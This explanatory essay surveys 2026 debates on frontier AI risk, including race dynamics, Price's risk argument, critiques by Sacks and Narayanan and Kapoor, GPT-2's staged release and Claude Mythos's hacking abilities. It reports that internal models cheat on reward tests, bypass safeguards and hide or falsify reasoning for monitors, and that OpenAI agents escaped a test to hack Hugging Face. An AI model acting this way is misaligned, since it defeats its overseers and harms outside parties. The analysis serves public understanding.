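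One assumption behind the reply is that rivals would soon reach the same capabilities. The recent record mostly supports this, since a Chinese model that anyone can download caught up with Claude Mythos 5 on a British hacking test within about half a year. But rivals may move fast partly because the leader does. Suppose that a careless company working without competition would run a 10% risk of disaster. A careful company then joins the field. Its example lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, but the race makes both companies hurry, which raises it by 4. The risk is now 11%, even though the newcomer is the more careful of the two. Nobody knows how large either effect is, and Amodei's account of recruits is evidence only that the first exists.

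Competition could also weaken the careful company's own standards. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that automation. Altman, however, told the Security Council that OpenAI was not locked in a race and, as Stanciuc reports, that it had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. If OpenAI can slow down alone without merely handing the lead to somebody worse, the claim that it must keep building because of its rivals is much weaker.

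Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the usual model of such a contest, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. Whether the companies are in one depends on how seriously they take their own warnings. The table gives invented values for company A. In the last column, A loses 100 points if there is a disaster, which has a 5% chance of happening if one company presses on and a 7% chance if both do.

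| What the companies do | Value to A, ignoring disaster | Value to A, counting disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 6 | 6 |
| A presses on, B slows down | 10 | 5 |
| A slows down, B presses on | 0 | −5 |
| Both press on | 4 | −3 |

If A ignores disaster, it should press on whatever B does, because it gets 10 points rather than 6 when B slows down and 4 rather than 0 when B presses on. If A counts disaster, it should still press on when B does, but when B slows down, A gains by slowing down too. A then no longer needs to be forced to slow down, but it does need to know what B is doing, which evaluators inside both companies could tell it. If the danger is smaller, A can again gain by pressing on alone. For example, if one company pressing on creates only a 2% chance of disaster, A gets 8 points for pressing on alone and 6 for slowing down with B.

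So the developers' reply justifies building while others build, but also commits them to stopping, or at least slowing, once others verifiably do the same. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses a similar choice: whether to start recursive self-improvement while another party faces the same decision. He argues that people do not yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about how the process would turn out, so real companies would largely have to guess the entries in such a table.

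Real negotiations would also involve more than two parties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that at that year's World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected new global governance of AI outright. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but Washington and Moscow did sign arms treaties, and people who predict that AI will transform the world within a few years have little basis for ruling out a treaty because it would be unprecedented.

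To outsiders the reply sounds like an excuse, partly because every competitor can use it. Anthropic can point to OpenAI, both can point to China, and a careless company can say the same thing as a careful one. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had held back. The company also profits from going ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, then points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in third place can plausibly say that its withdrawal would change little, but this is harder for the leader to say because the others cite its speed as their reason to hurry.

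ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models since their calls for pacing. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting, so the releases do not quite contradict those calls. But a commitment to slow down "as much as necessary", as he put it to the council, constrains nobody until somebody else can decide what is necessary. Actions that involve a sacrifice would be more persuasive than speeches. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, whose report ABC News carried, that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. If outsiders could confirm how long the pause lasted and what the company gave up, it would be more persuasive than Altman's assurance that the company is able to slow down.

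### A small chance of a very large harm

People can take the warnings seriously without believing that disaster is likely. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends a rule from ordinary safety work: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Price, a philosopher who helped found Cambridge's research centre on existential risk, was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

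Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing one heart attack may kill somebody. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In both places, the burden of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a danger to the whole species would be the worst mistake of all, so anyone who wants to set the concern aside, even an expert, has to meet a very high standard of proof.

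Expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction has an expected loss of 8 million lives. Price suggests using commercial aviation's accident rate, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. At one chance in 10 million, the expected loss from extinction would still be 800 lives, enough people to fill several airliners.

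The calculation shows that the danger deserves attention, but not what to do about it. Suppose that slowing AI for a year would cause 4 million deaths by delaying new medicines, but would lower the chance of extinction from 2% to 1.9%. That reduction would save 8 million lives in expectation, so the delay would be worthwhile. If the chance fell from 2% to only 1.98%, the reduction would save 1.6 million lives in expectation, fewer than the 4 million lost to the delay. Price's rule therefore supports neither Amodei's slowdown nor Soares's ban without an estimate of how much each would reduce the risk. A slowdown might even increase the risk if it let a reckless rival take the lead.

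Critics object that all these probabilities are subjective. Nobody has a record of past civilisations that built advanced AI, so a 2% chance of extinction is a judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance above 10% and many sceptics put it at practically zero, but multiplying either estimate by the number of lives at stake still gives a large number.

Price replies that people who manage risks have always had to work with rough expert judgements. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, argued for hours that the launch was too dangerous, but managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed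 by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but their estimate was far closer, since the programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights before it ended in 2011.

But the engineers knew a machine that had already flown, and Thiokol's team had designed the part that failed. Researchers who forecast what a future AI system will do have much less evidence, as Price partly concedes. His stronger point is that declining to estimate the risk doesn't avoid the choice, because carrying on as before is also a choice. A listener might be 95% sure that the worried experts are entirely wrong and allow a 5% chance that they are right to put the danger at 10%. Her own estimate would then be 0.5%, or 40 million expected deaths. To get below Price's aviation limit, she would have to give the experts less than one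 chance in a million of being right, which is hard to justify when leading figures in the field disagree.

Such reasoning can fall into a well-known trap that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, a stranger can demand anything by threatening a large enough harm. Price concedes that this is a reasonable point but answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer again relies on the disputed estimates, and it works only if the people who make them have some relevant expertise. This is why he spends much of the paper on whose warnings deserve consideration.

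### What people inside the field believe

If the warnings were only a sales message, the companies' own researchers would have little reason to repeat them in private. The July statement is weak evidence of sincerity, because Pachocki signed it and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. An Axios report of November 24, 2026, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, is stronger evidence. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates and reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe to release. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, others wanted the companies to stop training new ones entirely, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

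The employees had specific technical reasons for concern. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, and more capable models get better at cheating on the tests that earn them rewards, including by bypassing their own safeguards. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but according to Axios' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for their monitors.

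OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe. This is a fair point against Anthropic's more cautious employees, because the Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test.

The report is good evidence that the fear is sincere, because staff would not accuse their own executives of greed as part of a marketing plan. It is weaker evidence that most employees share the fear, because it gives no count beyond "many" and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Anthropic's employees in particular may well be more worried than equally expert people elsewhere, since Amodei says many recruits joined because of its responsible practices.

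Insiders may also have seen more of what the models can do. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic that used a model customers could not buy and produced 31 million tokens (words and pieces of words) in about 36 hours. That is roughly ten times what a customer could get in that time from a $200-a-month subscription used to its limit. An outsider who judges the warnings by a chatbot at home is therefore judging a different system, used on a much smaller scale. But the outsider also has to take the insiders' word for what they saw.

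The worry extends beyond the staff who spoke to Axios. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. How well that majority represents the field depends on whom the pollsters asked and who chose to answer. The category "slowing or stopping" also groups Amodei with Soares, because it covers both a developer who wants another year for safety research and a campaigner who wants the work to end.

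## The view that the danger is exaggerated or ordinary

Some people who expect a great deal from AI still reject the warnings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House "AI and crypto czar" until March 2026, sees AI as a source of growth and national strength, and he considers the warnings a political tactic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI may change the world as much as electricity did and take a similar number of decades to do it. Both positions are compatible with powerful models, so a new benchmark record does not refute either one.

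### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

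Sacks sees a different danger in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 he expected open-source models and a division of labour among many companies to prevent any single superintelligence from capturing all the value. That November he called the threat "Orwellian", not existential, according to Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*. By May 2026 he was comparing Anthropic's rise to Standard Oil's on the podcast he co-hosts, according to Shortform's episode summary, *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg* (2026). That August he wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize", as quoted in Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026).

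This is close to a double claim of his own, that the models are powerful and that their power is dangerous if one company or government controls it. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a hostile review of another episode, reports that the podcast's hosts even agreed repeatedly that existential risk from AI is real.

His tone hardened in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", Hallas reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). A simpler explanation that fits the known facts is that the companies exploited a resignation they had not planned. ABC News reported that they saw Coxon's post as a chance to present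 themselves as cautious just before they sold shares to the public, but Coxon wanted a pause, which Amodei opposes.

Sacks has interests too. Gizmodo reported that his firm, Craft Ventures, funded a startup in July 2025 that makes AI tools for federal contractors, although the firm said it had sold much of its AI holdings. The startup's press release mentioned his White House role. An investor in AI has a reason to play down its dangers, but that doesn't prove Sacks wrong, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't prove Amodei wrong.

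### How a rule can favour the company that asked for it

Suppose a law requires every new frontier model to pass a safety test that costs $50 million and takes three months. The fee is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 25% for a challenger that takes in $200 million. While they wait for their results, the large company keeps selling its previous model, but the challenger may have nothing to sell and still has to pay its staff. Investors foresee this and put their money elsewhere. A developer of open-weight models may fail the test if it has to show how it will monitor users. The regulator also needs experts to write the test and finds many of them at the large company, where they have learned to see their employer's habits as good practice.

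None of this requires anyone to lie. Sacks alleges something more deliberate, that Anthropic spreads fear in order to get such rules.

Amodei answered in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Kahn reports that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Such an exemption would spare the challenger in the example, but it would not help a company just above the threshold, which may be the most likely to overtake Anthropic.

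Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July Amodei had also called for tighter controls on the chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) that help China develop open-weight models. Apart from any effect on security, those controls would hold back some of Anthropic's rivals. The other side also had products to sell. Three days earlier Nvidia, which makes the chips, had rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open models.

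Sacks predicted that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", with long queues like those at the American offices that license drivers, and would put America at a disadvantage against China. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow many rules, which big chains probably find easier. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less reassuring about an industry with only a handful of leading companies, where losing one or two would matter. Kahn also notes that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's, though a labelling rule does not delay a model for months.

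Even if Sacks is right about the rules, the warning behind them may be true. Suppose a maker of fire doors campaigns for a law requiring them in every hotel. The company will profit and makers of ordinary doors will lose business, but hotel fires are still a real danger. If the law also requires a hinge the company has patented, that is good evidence of capture, but it isn't evidence about the risk of fire. With AI, the equivalents of the hinge are details such as the threshold, the choice of testers and the treatment of models already on sale. Anthropic's models could be dangerous even if its preferred rules might entrench the company, though that danger would not make the rules good.

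### Slowing down without a waiver

Sacks proposed that the companies slow down if they want to, without asking for anything in return. He told them the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability.

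It is a fair challenge to executives who say they want to slow down. But antitrust law often forbids rivals from agreeing to delay their products, and their lawyers may want stronger assurance than a post on X before relying on Sacks's view of the law.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for the harm that a defective product causes. Constantin notes that European law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026, so a victim need not prove negligence. The threat of having to pay is a good deterrent when the harm is moderate and its cause is clear, but a poor one when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $20 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion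 and the release looks profitable. If the damage included human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Liability can therefore do what Sacks expects of it only if catastrophe is very unlikely, and in these statements he supports that premise mainly by casting suspicion on the people who deny it.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, and that people can and should keep control of it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who were won over because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood the thesis. Other sceptics, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, rely on the limits of the models.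 In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport argues that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough on its own, a claim that better models could disprove.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow spread of those products through society. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and retrained their workers. Productivity statistics barely reflected those gains for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Generative AI may have followed a similar course at first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

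Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. In the usual account of loss of control, growing capability first gives AI systems power, and the powerful systems then act against people. They argue that those who fear superintelligence see little hope of preventing the first step and so try to make the systems benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing the first step. For example, a bank could let a brilliant model look for fraud but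 give it no means of moving money, have staff approve its recommendations, and install a switch that cuts it off when it behaves oddly. The model could then become much better at mathematics without gaining any new permissions.

They also doubt that a dangerously misaligned system would get far enough to do great harm. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison is helpful, but it assumes there is enough time to do the research. The astronomers had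 seven years, while Amodei's forecast of a botnet attack allows at most one.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like Price's, which combine small probabilities with huge losses. They object that the probabilities are subjective and that a policy meant to reduce the risk may increase it. Price's reply that carrying on as before is also a choice does not fully answer them, because they also want change. They favor measures that would help whichever side is right, such as funding research on risks, protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to be open about their systems.

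### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to mean restricting who can obtain powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, partly because the information available to a model is often not enough to identify a harmful request. A fraudulent email may look just like a marketing email, so they would put the main defences downstream of the model, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. Restriction also leaves many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw may expose them all.

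The restrictive measures they criticise include removing dual-use skills from models. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro partly supports their criticism, because the model could still hack well after Moonshot tried to remove such skills.

They clarified their position in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic arguments but not their views on safety. They wrote that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs and productivity, not to attackers, who can use AI before it is widely adopted. Whether misuse does great harm depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. In 2025 they had written that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders. They now conceded that AI might upset that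 balance, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. This is a change of emphasis more than a retraction, since the earlier essay had allowed that the balance could shift.

Their work on reliability helps explain how adoption can be slow while misuse is fast. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a proposal they and their co-authors made in February 2026 to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time, and each attempt is independent. A hospital that needs ten successes in a row will get them about once in a thousand tries, while a thief who needs one success in ten attempts will almost always get it. An agent may therefore be too unreliable for hospitals to adopt but still useful to criminals.

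The May essay also mentions Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient. Restricting access might help in the short run, they write, but open-weight models are only months behind. They can accept testing before release if it gives defenders time to prepare, but they fear that each restriction will soon need another to support it, until governments decide what researchers may publish. They recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

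### What the models of 2026 changed

The forecast that restriction gains only a few months has held up well, as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. But defenders have only those months to prepare. A small hospital cannot replace its old software that quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is not known for this kind of work. So even if resilience is the right policy, it could come too late.

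One of their comparisons is now out of date. They point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, that anyone could download them, and that the world coped. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks. It might find that a 500-character name crashes the program, but a skilled person would usually still have to turn the crash into an exploit. That skill was scarce, and frontier models can now do much of this work too.

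The July intrusion into Hugging Face is some evidence against their claim that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, because OpenAI's agents got out during an internal test. But OpenAI's response was much like the shutdown and redesign they would predict for the paperclip robot, although it came only after the agents had hacked another company. According to Kahn, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, tightened its test environments and monitoring, and kept some of its largest training runs on hold.

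They also predicted that poorly controlled AI would be too prone to error to make business sense. Anthropic nevertheless told investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", a line that Kornbluh (2026) quotes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. Companies list remote possibilities in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the line doesn't show that Anthropic plans to do this, but it does suggest that competition may lead companies to deploy a model before anyone has established that it is reliable.

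The evidence on the pace of research is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over AI development gradually. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 that argues from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Kornbluh reports that METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Both findings can be true, because agents may speed up research that people still direct. But if the pace keeps doubling, the change will soon be too fast to call gradual.

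Their economic argument has survived better, since they designed it to hold however fast the models improve. In May 2026 Thompson could still point to average economic growth and unemployment below 5% in the United States. These figures are little evidence about the danger of an attack, which could do enormous damage without first changing the labour market. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from the same month, suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

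Of their predictions, the most important to the distinction between capability and power is that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, the bank's precautions look much weaker, because a model with no means of moving money could still persuade an employee to move it.

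## Whether past warnings were borne out: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Gary Marcus's formula of "Scare, hype, release" rests on two cases, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. Both companies later released what they had withheld, or something close to it, and no disaster followed. Someone who trusts the companies can look at the same events and conclude that the precautions worked. Four questions help to tell these readings apart:

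- Did the model have the capability that its maker described?
- Was it plausible at the time that an open release would do harm?
- Did harm follow?
- Would harm have followed without the precautions?

Suppose a lifeguard sees a shark and closes the beach. The shark was real and could have bitten a swimmer. It bit nobody, but because the beach was empty, that doesn't show whether it would have bitten somebody if the beach had stayed open.

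### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. If a user typed the opening of a news story, the model continued it in the same style, sometimes for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists possible misuses of such a system: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, and mass-producing abuse, spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving away passwords). The company said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and published a version less than a tenth of the size instead.

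OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not use the word "dangerous", though many people remember the company calling the model "too dangerous to release". The headline of The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) attributed a similar phrase, "too dangerous to share", to the company. OpenAI more tentatively called its release decision "an experiment" and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field more time for discussion. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar topics such as Brexit it produced reasonable text only about half the time.

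The headline had some basis, since a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse plainly sees some danger in releasing it. But the exact wording matters in judging whether the warning was borne out. OpenAI said that people needed time to study a possible danger, which is consistent with releasing the full model nine months later. If it had said that the model was too dangerous to release, the later release would look like a retraction.

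Many language researchers still disliked the decision to withhold GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) sums up their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records another complaint, that withholding the model made the work harder to replicate and verify. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment, even though, as CSET puts it, this particular work "was not especially risky".

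Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months before, but he thought that objection missed the point. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed, and he argued that showing something can be done is often harder than repeating it. He had been warning about the misuse of language models for some time, but few people outside the field had listened until OpenAI gave them a demonstration.

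Howard then estimated how long OpenAI's decision could delay a rival. The previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so a rival would need about 80 processors to train it in a month. A server with eight of them rented for $7.34 an hour, or roughly $5,300 a month. Ten servers would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 including failed attempts. He expected somebody to reproduce the model within a few months.

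He thought those months were worth having, just as security researchers give the owners of faulty software time to prepare before publishing the details. But a government that wanted to disrupt a foreign election could easily find $100,000, while the volunteers and small organisations that might defend against it could not. His conclusion on whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know." The same dilemma applies to any restricted release of a model that others can afford to copy, because the delay holds back poorly funded defenders for longer than well-funded attackers.

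### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released a larger version in May, a still larger one in August and the full model in November. It let outside researchers study the bigger versions before releasing them publicly. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that researchers were still divided over whether the original decision had been a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

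In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI described a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen among the model's outputs beforehand, as a propagandist presumably would. The study therefore showed that the capability was real, but more for a person working with the model than for the model alone.

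The Cornell researchers also asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions out of 10. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as one reason for releasing the full model in November. This argument from marginal risk is reasonable, since anyone could already download a model that was nearly as convincing.

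The same announcement reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, but OpenAI had not seen anyone do so outside research. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but saw no sign that they had written the code to do it.

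That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because machine-written text is hard to recognise. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the machine's articles and 95% of those written by people. It would flag 95 of the machine's articles but also 495 written by people, so about five in six flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, which OpenAI thought was likely the minimum a working system would need, about one flag in eleven would be wrong. A careful propagandist could have used GPT-2 in 2019 without anyone noticing, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Its finding also covered a period when the public had only the smaller versions.

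It is harder to say whether OpenAI's restraint prevented any harm. By August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, so a determined government could have done it too. But several other groups also held back. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington explicitly adopted staged release, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. CSET describes an independent researcher, Conor Leahy, who announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then kept it private after talking to the company and others. Critics who said that the model would get out anyway had underestimated how many others would follow OpenAI's example.

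Still, no major disinformation campaign is known to have relied on the full model since its release in November 2019, which suggests that GPT-2 would have done little damage if OpenAI had released it in full in February. OpenAI seems to have seen the staged release partly as practice. It kept to its stages even though other organisations had released larger models since August, because it wanted to give the field a complete test case. It also expected misuse to become more likely as models grew more coherent.

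### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic made a much stronger claim in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws over a few weeks that were unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that if such skills spread to careless or hostile users, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

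*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff looked for the flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies then examined the most promising files, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and wrote reports. A final copy read each report and discarded the trivial ones. Human experts checked the most serious findings before Anthropic told the software's maintainers.

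One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data over the internet, they number the pieces, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived so that the sender can fill the gaps. OpenBSD kept a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported range was valid but did not check the start, so an attacker could report a range that began about two billion numbers away from the real data. That distance was too large for the program's arithmetic, and the range was treated as beginning both before the gap and after the last piece received. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the entry it had just deleted, and crashed.

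An attacker could use this flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the internet, but not to take it over. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

Anthropic's clearest evidence of a leap concerned exploits. The company tested Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Carlini and colleagues also write that engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. The researchers did not set out to teach the model this skill, which they attribute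 to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The partners were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said its eventual goal was for customers to use equally capable models safely once it had developed better safeguards. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

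### The technical objections

Critics replied within days. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, Marcus objected that the testers had switched off sandboxing, which confines a program so that a successful attack cannot spread. He also argued that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He felt that "we were played" but accepted the demonstration as proof that regulators and engineers had work to do.

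The objection about sandboxing is right about the Firefox test, which shows that the model could write exploits but not that it could break into a fully protected browser. The objection does not apply to another case Anthropic reported. Carlini and colleagues write that the model chained four flaws together and escaped both of the sandboxes around a web browser. They withheld the details because the flaws had not yet been fixed, so in April readers had to take their word for it.

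Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that none of this was new. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known flaws researchers gave it, and Anthropic had already announced that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown ones. On one well-known security benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport called solid incremental progress. But Mythos Preview also failed about half as often as Opus 4.6, so how large the step looks depends partly on whether one compares successes or failures. The benchmark scores also provide little information about the jump from 2 exploits to 181.

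Newport cited an experiment by Stanislav Fort, a security researcher, in which eight cheap open-weight models all found a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. He also cited the head of Hugging Face, who had reported that small models recovered much of Anthropic's analysis. A reader commented that both reports described the same experiment, and that the researchers had given each small model the faulty passage of code, often with a hint about what to consider. Mythos had searched whole programs, which is harder than confirming a flaw in a passage already singled out. The researchers argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search in a similar way, as Anthropic's ranking of files does, but they had not shown cheap models doing the entire job.

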